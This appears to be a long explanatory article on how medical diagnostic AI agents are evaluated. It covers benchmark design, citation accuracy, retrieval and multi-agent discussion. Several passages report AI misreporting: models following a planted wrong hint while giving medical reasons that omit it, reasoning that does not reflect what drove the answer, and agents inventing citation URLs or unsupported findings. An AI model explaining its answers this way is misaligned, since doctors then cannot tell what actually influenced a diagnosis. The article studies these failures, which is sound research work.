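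Doctors then worked through 311 of the same cases, chatting with the simulated patient and ordering tests through a screen that resembled hospital software. MIRA got 87.8% right, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians who divided the cases among themselves and 71.1% for a second group of six, mostly doctors in training. The difference between MIRA and the board-certified group is statistically significant, but that calculation treats the cases, not the doctors, as the sample, and four physicians are too few to tell us much about doctors in general.

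The way the researchers selected cases raises a bigger doubt. They kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched the diagnosis at discharge. This was reasonable because MIRA would see only the first day's results, and some diseases become apparent later. But it means that the original emergency doctors, judged by the discharge diagnosis, scored 100% on these patients, while the doctors in the study scored 78%.

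Part of the shortfall must therefore come from the test conditions. The original doctors could see and examine the patient and had colleagues nearby. The study's doctors typed questions to a chatbot and had to select blood tests individually, because the researchers had removed the ready-made panels that hospitals use. MIRA worked under the same rules, but a program can select from a list of 246 blood tests far more easily than a person can. The comparison supports the claim that MIRA is better than these doctors at using this simulator, but leaves open whether it would beat them in an emergency department.

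### Measuring how well an agent orders tests

Ferber and colleagues also wanted to know whether MIRA ordered sensible tests. Counting how many of the hospital's tests it ordered would reward an agent for ordering everything. They used the Tversky distance instead, a measure of how far one list is from another that can penalise additions more than omissions:

```
distance = 1 − shared / (shared + 2 × extra + 1 × missed)
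```

"Shared" is the number of tests on both lists, "extra" is the number that only the agent ordered, and "missed" is the number that only the hospital ordered. A distance of 0 means the lists are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. The formula gives an extra test twice the weight of a missed one.

Suppose that the hospital ordered ten blood tests for a patient, and three doctors each place their own order:

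| Doctor | Shared | Extra | Missed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 − 6/10 = 0.40 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 − 6/18 = 0.67 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 − 3/10 = 0.70 |

Doctor B orders the same six useful tests as Doctor A plus four others, which raises the distance from 0.40 to 0.67. Doctor C orders only three tests, all useful, but scores worst. Even with the double penalty on extra tests, a doctor who orders few tests can score badly because the measure treats everything the hospital ordered as correct.

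For blood tests, MIRA's distance was 0.607, against 0.784 for the board-certified doctors. The hospital records contained about 36 blood values per patient, of which MIRA requested 51.1% and the doctors 28.3%. A doctor who requested 28.3% of the recorded values and nothing else would already have a distance of about 0.72. So most of the doctors' distance comes from ordering less than the hospital did, and the missing panels may explain much of why they ordered less. Their score is therefore weak evidence that they left out anything the patient needed.

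For imaging, the doctors matched more of the recorded scans than MIRA did (61.5% against 55.3%), but their distance was larger (0.628 against 0.508), presumably because they also ordered more scans that the hospital had not. Unnecessary scans are expensive and can expose patients to radiation, so the smaller distance counts in MIRA's favour. For microbiology, the difference was not significant.

### What the referees objected to

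The journal published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*. The reports concern earlier drafts, in which the system was called AIDOC. The researchers renamed it MIRA after a referee pointed out that an established radiology company already uses the name AIDOC.

The first draft compared the agent only with the group of six doctors. Four were residents, one of whom had just passed the licensing exam, and the other two were a radiologist and a specialist in blood diseases and cancer. The referees thought this group too small and too junior to support a claim about "human physicians". The researchers replied that German emergency departments rely heavily on residents, but they also recruited the four board-certified doctors, each with 7 to 11 years of practice. MIRA's lead then shrank from 16.7 percentage points to 9.7, and the final paper puts the harder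 comparison first. One referee had asked for board-certified emergency specialists, but Germany has no such certification.

The most misleading number in the draft concerned the drugs patients were already taking at home. AIDOC's orders matched 94.6% of these drugs, and the doctors' orders matched 5.1%. AIDOC's instructions required it to list every drug, but some doctors wrote "continue home meds", a normal shorthand in emergency departments, and the scoring counted this as no match. A referee objected that the gap measured "compliance with a system prompt, not clinical competence".

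The researchers had asked the doctors to write out the drugs, but accepted the point and gave full credit for the shorthand. According to another referee comment on the revised draft, the board-certified doctors departed from the hospital record in only 11.5% of decisions once the shorthand was credited. They were a different group from the doctors who scored 5.1%, so this isn't an exact before-and-after comparison, but the scoring clearly caused most of the original gap. The final paper reports that MIRA recovered 95.2% of the home drugs and that 99.6% of the drugs it listed were correct. The second figure was included because the referee insisted on a check for over-ordering.

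The same referee asked what the remaining 11.5% meant. If experienced doctors often disagree with the record, there may be several acceptable ways to treat a patient, and an agent could look better just by matching what one hospital happened to do. This objection also applies to the Tversky scores.

Another worry was that the scoring might favour MIRA. At least five judges based on GPT-4o had scored the main results, MIRA also runs on GPT-4o, and a model might prefer answers worded like its own. In response, a board-certified doctor rechecked samples without knowing which answers came from the agent. He agreed with the diagnosis judge on 96.5% of 200 cases and found no sign that the judge's mistakes favoured either side, though the direct check for this bias covered only 37 patients.

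The referees had less success in widening the range of diseases. Every patient in the main test had one of eight diagnoses, and one referee noted that emergency departments see many people with vague complaints or several illnesses at once. The researchers answered that neither MIRA nor the doctors saw the list of eight, and that many patients had other illnesses and some took more than 30 drugs. This is a fair answer to doubts about how difficult the cases were, but the final paper uses the same eight diagnoses, so its 88.9% can't be read as accuracy across emergency medicine.

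A referee later asked for a warning that GPT-4o might have been trained on MIMIC-IV. Ferber and colleagues think this unlikely, because researchers must register to download the data, but they can't rule it out, and in the final paper they describe MIRA's performance as a possible upper bound. For SDBench, Nori and colleagues guarded against the same problem by holding back the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the older cases.

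### Tests on less tidy records

Some studies use real, largely unedited hospital notes. They mostly test language models on their own, not agents, but they show whether the models can still diagnose patients from ordinary medical records.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known study. An earlier version, as Nori and colleagues describe it, gave a model NEJM cases and teaching cases as fixed summaries. The researchers later added a test on randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department, using the unedited text of their records at triage, at the first assessment by a doctor, and at admission. The model outperformed attending physicians who read the same text, and its lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least. This is more convincing than a result on teaching cases, because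 nobody had chosen the patients for their interest or tidied up their stories. However, the physicians couldn't examine the patients.

In a larger study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the notes, laboratory results and scans of 539 inpatients at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a busy public hospital in Johannesburg. The models had no tools and couldn't request more information. Staff transcribed the handwritten notes without cleaning them up, but the researchers left out patients whose records lacked a history or an essential investigation, so the remaining records were fairly complete.

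Pairs of senior specialists studied 300 of the cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. Three language models then scored every answer, along with the diagnosis the ward doctors had recorded at the time, from 1 to 5 against the specialists' diagnosis. The ten models averaged between 2.91 and 3.36 for diagnosis, while the ward doctors averaged 2.72.

The researchers picked 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the ward disagreed strongly on them, so the sample was not representative. On the other 139, chosen mostly at random, the ward's score rose to 2.88, but its combined score for diagnosis and safety was still below every model's. The ward doctors had also worked under time pressure and written their notes to treat patients rather than to be scored. Even so, this is the comparison a hospital would care about, because it compares the models with the care that patients actually received.

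Under the stricter, uncalibrated scoring, 10% to 18% of each model's answers posed a serious risk to the patient, compared with 22% for the ward. After Bassett and colleagues adjusted the scores to match those of human specialists, every rate fell below 3%. The ranking of the models and the ward is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

The study also tested its own reference standard. The hospital's most senior panels made new diagnoses for the 20 cases in which the models and the specialists disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher against these new diagnoses than the original specialists did. This doesn't show that the models are generally better than specialists, because the senior panels could see both earlier answers and specialist errors are most likely in cases with such extreme disagreement. But some of the models' apparent mistakes, including some of the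 dangerous ones, were probably correct diagnoses that the specialists had missed.

### What a simulation cannot show

Every patient in these tests has an illness that doctors eventually diagnosed. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that SDBench's NEJM cases include no healthy people and no one with a harmless complaint, so they couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with stomach pain and 50 of them have appendicitis. An agent that recognised 48 of the 50 would score very well in MIRA's main test, which includes only patients like those 50. But if it also diagnosed appendicitis in 95 of the other 950, about two-thirds of its appendicitis diagnoses would be wrong.

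Ferber and colleagues also tested MIRA on patients who could go home. Because MIMIC-IV has too little information about such patients, they wrote 80 cases based on 20 real patients with pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. MIRA admitted everyone who needed admission. Among those who could safely have gone home, it also admitted 6 of the 20 with a clot and 3 of the 22 with pneumonia. These errors are safer than sending home someone who needs admission, but they would take up beds that a full hospital needs.

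The simulated patients are also unusually good at describing their illness. MIRA's patient agent draws on a discharge summary that a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known, and one referee called the agent a "perfect historian". The researchers responded by checking its answers. It replied consistently to reworded questions 99.4% of the time and never revealed the diagnosis early in 933 conversations. These checks rule out cheating, but a real patient who forgets things and contradicts themselves would fail the consistency check.

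The researchers also gave the simulated patients awkward traits, such as being severely anxious, being convinced they had cancer, or speaking only German or French. MIRA's accuracy fell in all six conditions, by 1.2 to 10 percentage points. None of the drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Ferber and colleagues conclude that MIRA's performance was stable. But with only 80 patients per condition, a fairly large effect could easily go undetected. The biggest drop, in the condition labelled sex bias, deserves a larger test because its plausible range before the correction was 2.5 to 17.5 points.

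Much of the skill in diagnosis also lies in gathering the findings that these agents read as text. Someone has to press on the abdomen and notice that the patient flinches, and a radiologist has to find the shadow on the scan. MIRA receives both findings in words. An accident in the Johannesburg study gives some idea of how much written findings help. The researchers first supplied the radiologists' reports as images too small to read. When they reran the cases with legible reports, scores rose for six of the seven models they compared, even though the models had the scans both times. The largest increase was from 2.90 to 3.28 on the five-point scale.

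An agent's actions in these simulations don't affect the patient's condition. The patient doesn't get worse if MIRA prescribes the wrong drug or waits for a test result. One of MIRA's referees suggested an experiment in which a doctor would secretly play the part of the hospital's computer, adding delays and shortages and supplying realistic results for unexpected tests. The researchers agreed this would be valuable but said it would be a separate study. They also hadn't asked their doctors how realistic the simulation felt, and when the referee suggested asking, they thought the doctors' memories would be unreliable by then.

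The evidence also comes from few places. MIRA's patients, the MIMIC-IV-Rare patients and one of the two clinical case sets in the current SDBench all come from MIMIC-IV, which draws on one Boston hospital. The other SDBench set consists of case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, in the same city. DeepRare's results in Shanghai and Hunan and the Johannesburg study add other locations, but DeepRare's score fell from 78% to 29% between datasets, so a score from one hospital can't be assumed to hold at another.

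## How can a supported diagnosis be told from one that only sounds convincing?

A doctor with a new patient has no reference standard to score an agent against. They have only its answer, its reasons and its sources, and the reasons for a wrong diagnosis can read as well as those for a right one. Five checks help, and they get harder from first to last:

1. The source exists.
2. It contains what the agent attributes to it.
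3. It applies to this patient.
4. The diagnosis follows from the evidence.
5. The agent's answer really depended on that evidence.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, points out that a displayed citation often settles only whether the source exists.

### One answer, claim by claim

A hypothetical four-year-old has aching legs and has lost two baby teeth early, with the roots still attached. A blood test finds antinuclear antibodies, which are common in some autoimmune diseases. The child's alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that comes mainly from bone and liver, is 60 units per litre. An agent diagnoses juvenile arthritis and cites a source for each claim.

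| The agent's claim | Does the source exist? | Does it contain the claim? | Does it apply to this child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile arthritis can make a young child's legs ache | yes | yes | yes |
| Antinuclear antibodies are common in juvenile arthritis | yes | yes | yes |
| An alkaline phosphatase of 60 is normal | yes | yes | no, the range is for adults |

A result of 60 is very low for this child, because growing bones release a lot of this enzyme and a healthy four-year-old has far more of it than an adult. Together with the lost teeth, the low result suggests hypophosphatasia, an inherited disease in which a shortage of the enzyme weakens bones and teeth. A doctor who followed the last link might miss this, because it leads to a genuine laboratory range that includes 60.

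Removing the mistaken claim wouldn't rescue the diagnosis. Plenty of healthy children have antinuclear antibodies too, and a finding favours one disease over another only to the extent that it is more common in that disease. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Finding | Effect on the odds | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | arthritis is the more common disease | 50 to 1 for arthritis |
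| Antibodies | 3 times as common in arthritis | 150 to 1 for arthritis |
| Very low enzyme | 100 times as common in hypophosphatasia | 1.5 to 1 for arthritis |
| Early tooth loss | 30 times as common in hypophosphatasia | 20 to 1 for hypophosphatasia |

The calculation assumes that the findings are independent within each disease. An agent that mentions only the antibodies ends with odds of 150 to 1 in favour of the wrong disease, even though it has written nothing false.

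None of this shows whether the antibody result influenced the agent. To find out, someone would have to delete that result and run the case again. If the agent still diagnosed arthritis, it may have cited the antibodies only because they fit the diagnosis.

### Real papers, wrong claims

A language model without a search tool has to produce its references from memory, and it does this badly. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* describes a test in which three models had to cite a PubMed number for every clinical claim about rare nerve and muscle diseases. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave 577 different numbers, of which 15.3% belonged to relevant papers, 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 5.9% didn't exist. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so even a made-up number usually leads to a real paper, and checking that the source exists would have caught few of these errors.

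Search tools help a lot, but agents that use them still cite sources that don't support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave agents ten biomedical search tools and asked them about unsolved research questions. Of the 4,863 citations they produced, only 0.7% did not lead to a source. An LLM judge found that 15.9% of the rest didn't support the claim they were attached to, and a judge from a different model family put this at 10.6%. In one run, an agent wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The claim was roughly correct and the agent named the right trial in its text, but the citation number was wrong, and a reader who trusted the link without opening it would not have noticed.

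The best-known test of medical citations is SourceCheckup, a program that splits an answer into statements and checks each one against its cited sources. An early version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), covered 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Its judge, GPT-4, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reported that 50% to 90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their own sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half of answers were not fully supported.

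When whole answers are scored, an answer with ten statements fails if one of them lacks support, so figures for whole answers look worse than figures for individual statements. The definition of "supported" affects these figures even more. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation was genuine, and an LLM judge decided whether it supported the claim.

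Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims. The judge found that the quotations at least partly supported 97.7% of the claims but fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5.4 fully supported 75.6% of its claims, and GPT-5 mini, the best model, 78.3%. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Its main fault was therefore quoting too little, which is much less serious than making things up but still matters to a doctor, because the unsupported part of a claim might be the dose.

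A loose definition of support can also make a system look more reliable than it is. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* reports 99% "claim-support agreement" for its own tool, which draws its citations from a database of checked links between claims and papers. The figure comes from an audit in which GPT-4.1 compared 200 claims with the abstracts cited for them. It classified 53% of the claims as following from the abstract, 46% as on topic but going beyond what the abstract stated, and 1% as contradicting it. The 99% is the share of claims that the abstract didn't contradict, which is a much weaker result than "claim-support agreement" suggests.

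### Useless search results and ignored evidence

Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual way to give a model medical sources. Software searches a library for passages that match the question and gives the best matches to the model, which then writes its answer. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check every stage of this process for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of a medical licensing exam. The experts worked from a list of 1,924 facts that good answers would need, and made 80,482 judgements.

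Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages returned by the search contained any of the necessary facts, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 did. GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, then chose poorly from these passages. Fewer than half of those they cited were relevant. GPT-4o also left about half of the relevant passages uncited, and Llama left nearly three-quarters uncited.

Retrieving sources made the answers slightly worse. GPT-4o's factual accuracy, as rated by experts, fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. When the search missed a necessary fact, Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it had no passages. It seems to have left out facts it knew because they weren't in the passages.

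When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, 95.2% of its statements were still true, almost as many as when the passage was relevant (97.1%). The model probably drew these facts from its training data and cited whatever passage was available. A doctor who opened such a citation might reject a correct statement because the passage didn't support it.

Kim and colleagues then used the model's own draft reasoning to rewrite the search queries, and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. This beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models they tested, but the two strongest did no better than they did without retrieval. For a strong model, the main benefit of a search may be that it lets a doctor check the answer.

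In these tests, the software searched once and the model had to use those results, but an agent can search again. *DEEPMED* (2026) describes a medical search agent that usually proposes an answer first, then looks for evidence about it. Searching led it to correct a large share of its wrong first answers and rarely to change a right answer to a wrong one. This is good evidence that retrieved text can change an agent's answer.

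When an agent's answer lacks support, its trajectory can show where the problem arose. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of an agent that answers questions about cancer patients' files, reviewers could open every document the agent had cited or retrieved. They decided whether the agent had misread or ignored the right document, failed to find it, or needed information that the file didn't contain. Each problem needs a different fix. A better search engine, for example, would fix only the failure to find a document. *EviDx* (2026), a test for diagnostic agents, scores them separately on finding the key evidence and on using it in their final reasoning.

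### Applying evidence to a patient

Most tests of citations can't show whether a source applies to the patient, because they use general questions that don't describe one. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) includes questions with and without a patient. Ten models answered almost every question about guideline content correctly. They earned less than two-thirds of the available points when they had to apply the same sort of evidence to a described patient, and less than half when given complete laboratory reports.

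Part of this drop comes from the scoring. Some points required the model to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could interpret the case correctly and still lose those points. Every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it to a source, which fits this explanation. The benchmark probably overstates how badly models apply what they know, but knowing a guideline is clearly not enough to apply it well.

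Reviewers can directly score whether evidence applies to the patient. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), a study of a model that advises on liver cancer, uses a rubric that separately scores whether the guideline citations are correct and whether the evidence matches the patient's condition. In the case of the four-year-old, the adult laboratory range would get full marks for accuracy but none for relevance.

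### What DeepRare's reviewers checked

DeepRare's developers asked doctors to check its references as well as its diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues recruited ten senior specialists in rare diseases and picked 180 cases at random from eight datasets. Three specialists independently reviewed each case, with access to the patient's information, DeepRare's diagnoses and the list of references. They counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's final diagnosis. On average, they judged 95.4% of the references accurate.

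This good result suggests that DeepRare mostly cites real, reputable sources about the diseases it names, unlike models that cite from memory. But the abstract of the version Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* describes the figure as "95.4% agreement on its reasoning chains, confirming their validity", although the specialists were answering a narrower question.

The specialists rated whole references, so a paper about the right disease could count as accurate even if it didn't contain what DeepRare attributed to it. They also judged relevance to DeepRare's diagnosis, which might be wrong. If DeepRare diagnosed juvenile arthritis in the four-year-old with hypophosphatasia, a sound review of juvenile arthritis would meet the definition. The specialists must often have accepted references for wrong diagnoses, because DeepRare's first suggestion is wrong in about 43% of cases on average.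 If they had rejected the references for every wrong diagnosis, the score could hardly have reached 95% unless the sample was unusually easy.

The specialists also saw only the references that DeepRare listed. Every reference in a one-sided list can be accurate, and rating each one won't reveal a missing paper that points to a different disease. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that DeepRare's links between reasons and medical sources don't establish how the patient's findings affected the decision.

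The rejected references were of two main kinds. Some had plausible web addresses that DeepRare had invented when it had no real link to give. These led to the wrong page or to none, and DeepRare's filter for dead links can't catch the ones that lead to a working page. Others were irrelevant to the patient's real disease because the diagnosis was wrong. Under the study's definition, such a source could still count as accurate, so the specialists may not all have applied the definition in the same way.

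### Why DeepRare gets cases wrong

Zhao and colleagues also examined 200 randomly chosen cases in which DeepRare's first five suggestions did not include the right disease. Three specialists reviewed each case and sorted it by its main error.

| Main error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 82 | 41.0% |
| Chose a disease that looks almost the same | 77 | 38.5% |
| Chose a different disease with a related cause | 31 | 15.5% |
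| Got a medical fact wrong | 5 | 2.5% |
| Misused the retrieved evidence | 5 | 2.5% |

For example, DeepRare gave too much weight to antinuclear antibodies and too little to a very low alkaline phosphatase level, which is the mistake in the four-year-old's case. The specialists found the logical structure of such answers sound. Every step can be true and well sourced while the conclusion is wrong, because the findings are weighted incorrectly.

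If the specialists' categories are right, a perfect checker for factual errors and misused sources would have flagged only 10 of these 200 failures. To catch the other 190, someone has to compare the diagnosis with alternative diagnoses and look for findings that the explanation plays down or leaves out.

Look-alike diseases are a different problem, since better reasoning might not have helped. DeepRare often confused CTCF-related disorder with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, two genetic conditions that can produce nearly the same findings. In these tests it had only the findings, which were not enough to separate the two. The best answer would have named both and recommended a genetic test. A confident explanation for either one would be misleading even if all its citations were correct.

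These shares describe DeepRare's failures on lists of findings, and another system's could be different. The specialists also knew the answers were wrong when they sorted them, which makes it easier to see which finding should have counted for more. But factual and evidence errors are so rare here that even many more of them would not explain most of the failures.

### Did the answer depend on the evidence?

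To tell whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change something and run the model again, because reading the explanation isn't enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 exam questions, had the models name the clinical concepts behind each answer, and then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time.

One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a sign of DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and listed both the facial features and the heart defect among its reasons. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the facial features, but changed when they deleted the heart defect. Across all the models and questions, only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The figure was 21.2%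 for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones.

Bolla and colleagues conclude that many correct answers rest on shortcuts that the models justify afterwards. This may be true, but the test can't establish it. A patient with five typical signs of a disease still has it if the record omits one, so a good doctor's answer wouldn't change either. This would also explain why deletions had the least effect on easy questions. Some of the changes in answers may also be due to chance. OpenBioLLM, the weakest model, changed its answer after 28% of deletions, but about 27% of its repeated runs differed from its most common answer with nothing deleted.

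Planting a hint is a more convincing test, because a wrong hint gives the model no medical reason to change its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) added a line to 100 exam questions stating that a particular option was correct. Without the hint, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT followed it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did.

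A model might reasonably defer to a user who appears to know the answer, but it should then give the hint as its reason. Most of these explanations instead offered medical arguments for an option that the model would probably have rejected without the hint. A referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis could have the same effect on a diagnostic agent, and the doctor reading the agent's explanation would not learn that the letter had influenced it. The same study deleted reasoning steps one at a time, as Bolla and colleagues did with concepts, and only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

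Another approach is to alter a finding and check whether the written reasoning reflects the change. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed details in questions from four medical benchmarks, such as replacing "reports fever" with "does not report fever", or "acute" with "chronic". In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning didn't reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning still discussed the acute form.

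Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers are not evidence of a fault. The models' reasoning is stronger evidence, because it mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. Xu and colleagues also cut or corrupted the models' written reasoning partway through and had them continue, which made almost no difference to accuracy. However, the 72.9% comes from 11 open models, most of them small, and the one trained for general step-by-step reasoning did better, at 51%. Today's leading models may behave quite differently.

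All three studies used multiple-choice questions that present the whole case at once. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness "the clearest gap" in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning and recommends extending such tests to written lists of possible diagnoses.

Bao and colleagues have gone furthest in testing whether evidence supports the diagnoses of an agent that works through real hospital records. At each step, their system, Decision2Care, gives a probability for every available option, and simple rules turn the probabilities into actions. It writes no explanations. The system diagnosed 546 emergency patients from the MIMIC-IV records with 86.5% accuracy. The researchers then removed one source of evidence at a time and repeated the diagnosis.

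| Evidence removed | Patients who had it | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | 24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | 16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase, all patients | 152 | 9.9 points |
| Lipase and amylase, pancreatitis only | 37 | 54.1 points |

Doctors measure the enzymes lipase and amylase to diagnose pancreatitis. Removing any other source of information did not change the agent's accuracy on pancreatitis, so the agent relied on the right test. When the researchers replaced the decisive results with normal ones, overall accuracy dropped to 22.2%.

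The method can also locate the cause of a mistake. Decision2Care was confident but wrong in four cases, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report. Without that report, the agent got three of the four right. One of these was arguably not a mistake. The scan was from the day after the patient's gallbladder operation, and the agent diagnosed the bleeding described in the report. The diagnosis in the hospital's file was the gallbladder disease that had led to the operation.

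Decision2Care produces no written reasoning, so these results don't show whether an agent like MIRA gives faithful explanations. The same test would work on such an agent, though. Bao and colleagues ran a newer version of MIRA on the same patients for at most 15 cents a case, so repeating a case ten times with a different piece of evidence missing each time would cost no more than about $1.50. If the explanation had given lipase as the main reason for the diagnosis, and the diagnosis changed when the lipase result was removed, the doctor would have good reason to trust that part of the explanation.

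*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports an experiment in which three general-purpose agents had to decide whether to carry out a task. When the researchers withheld a decisive record, the agents became much less likely to act, but they still acted in about half of the runs. Medical agents may do better or worse, but acting without a decisive record would be dangerous in a hospital.

### Is an explanation useful if it isn't the real cause?

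Some researchers would reply that faithfulness matters less than it seems. Doctors often recognise a disease at a glance and work out their reasons afterwards, and their colleagues judge those reasons on their merits. Xu and colleagues distinguish "decorative" reasoning, which doesn't drive the answer, from reasoning that misdescribes what did. Decorative reasoning could still help a reader check the answer, and their tests don't show that it misleads anyone. Zhang and colleagues want quotations beside each claim so that a busy clinician can verify it on the spot.

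This reply is largely right for a single patient. If the sources are genuine and apply to the patient, and the findings as a whole favour the diagnosis over the alternatives, the doctor has good reason to accept it, however the agent reached it.

An agent's explanation is less convincing as a guide to what the agent will do with other patients. If the agent followed a hint in a referral letter but its explanation does not mention the hint, the doctor has no warning that the agent will fail when the next letter is wrong. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers do help predict their behaviour when the input changes, although it also documents explanations that misled all five models making the predictions. That work is not specific to medicine, and an explanation can improve predictions on average while omitting the influence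 that matters for a particular patient.

The reply also holds only if the doctor can see all the relevant evidence. An agent that has settled on arthritis can write an explanation in which every claim is checkable but leave out the child's low alkaline phosphatase. The doctor would find that result only by going back to the chart.

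## Do several agents check one another, or only agree?

Three agents can be more accurate together than any of them alone. Suppose each diagnoses 80% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake on a case doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong about it. A majority vote is right whenever at least two of the three are right:

```
all three right     0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8       = 0.512
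exactly two right   3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2   = 0.384
majority right      0.512 + 0.384         = 0.896
```

If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, voting leaves accuracy at 80%. Voting can still help when agents share many of their errors. If half of each agent's errors come from cases that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is right 86.9% of the time.

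Majority voting lowers accuracy when each agent is usually wrong. If three independent agents are each right 40% of the time, at least two are right in only 35.2% of cases. Models often score this low on rare diseases, so a team of agents has to recognise the best argument rather than count votes.

Most teams of medical AI agents consist of copies of one model with different job titles in their instructions. The copies learned from the same text, so they lack the same facts, and they read the same case description, so a misleading detail can mislead them all. Their answers vary a little because a language model picks its words partly at random. A vote can remove an occasional slip caused by this randomness, but it can't supply knowledge that every copy lacks. Telling a copy to act as a cardiologist doesn't give it more knowledge of cardiology. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for AI second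 opinions, notes that most studies create their specialists through instructions alone, without extra training or outside checks of competence.

Models from different companies also share more mistakes than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two models, from Google and Writer, that have no publicly known connection. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of about 12,000 exam questions, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong option out of nine.

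### Inside 14,400 team runs

Researchers have to read agents' discussions to find out whether the agents check one another or only agree. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, using a method they call MedAgentAudit. They ran six published team designs on 100 questions from each of six medical question sets. Three sets contain text questions from exams and research abstracts, and three contain questions about scans and pathology images. They ran each design on every question with each of four models, which gave 2,400 runs per design.

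In a typical design, several agents answer separately, a coordinating agent merges their answers, and the agents review the result. If they still disagree, they start another round. Every agent in a team ran on the same model.

Using several agents together made little difference to accuracy. Across all questions, the models alone were right 73.7% of the time, and the six multi-agent designs scored between 70.2% and 74.3%. If three agents with 73.7% accuracy made independent errors, a majority would be right about 83% of the time. Either the copies of a model made mostly the same mistakes, or their discussions failed to correct the mistakes they didn't share.

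GPT-5.2 labelled the errors in 720 discussions, and two clinical experts merged its labels into ten types of failure. Experts then read 360 other discussions and found no new types. An automated auditor running on Gemini-3-Flash checked for these ten types at fixed points in all 14,400 runs, without interfering.

| Failure | What happens | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported observation | An agent reports a finding that isn't in the text or image | 16.63% |
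| Ignored input | An agent answers without using the image or text in question | 4.59% |
| Wrong specialists | The team lacks the specialty that the case needs | 22.71% |
| Unused specialist knowledge | An agent with a specialist title gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% |
| Repetition | An agent restates an initial view without adding or checking anything | 98.42% |
| Unresolved conflict | Agents make incompatible claims and leave them standing | 9.33% |
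| Suppressed minority | A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |
| Authority bias | The decision relies on an agent's title or polished wording, not on a check of its claim | 28.76% |
| Ignored contradiction | Agents choose the same answer for incompatible reasons | 5.48% |
| Self-contradiction | The answer changes between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% |

*Each share covers only the cases in which the auditor could look for that failure.*

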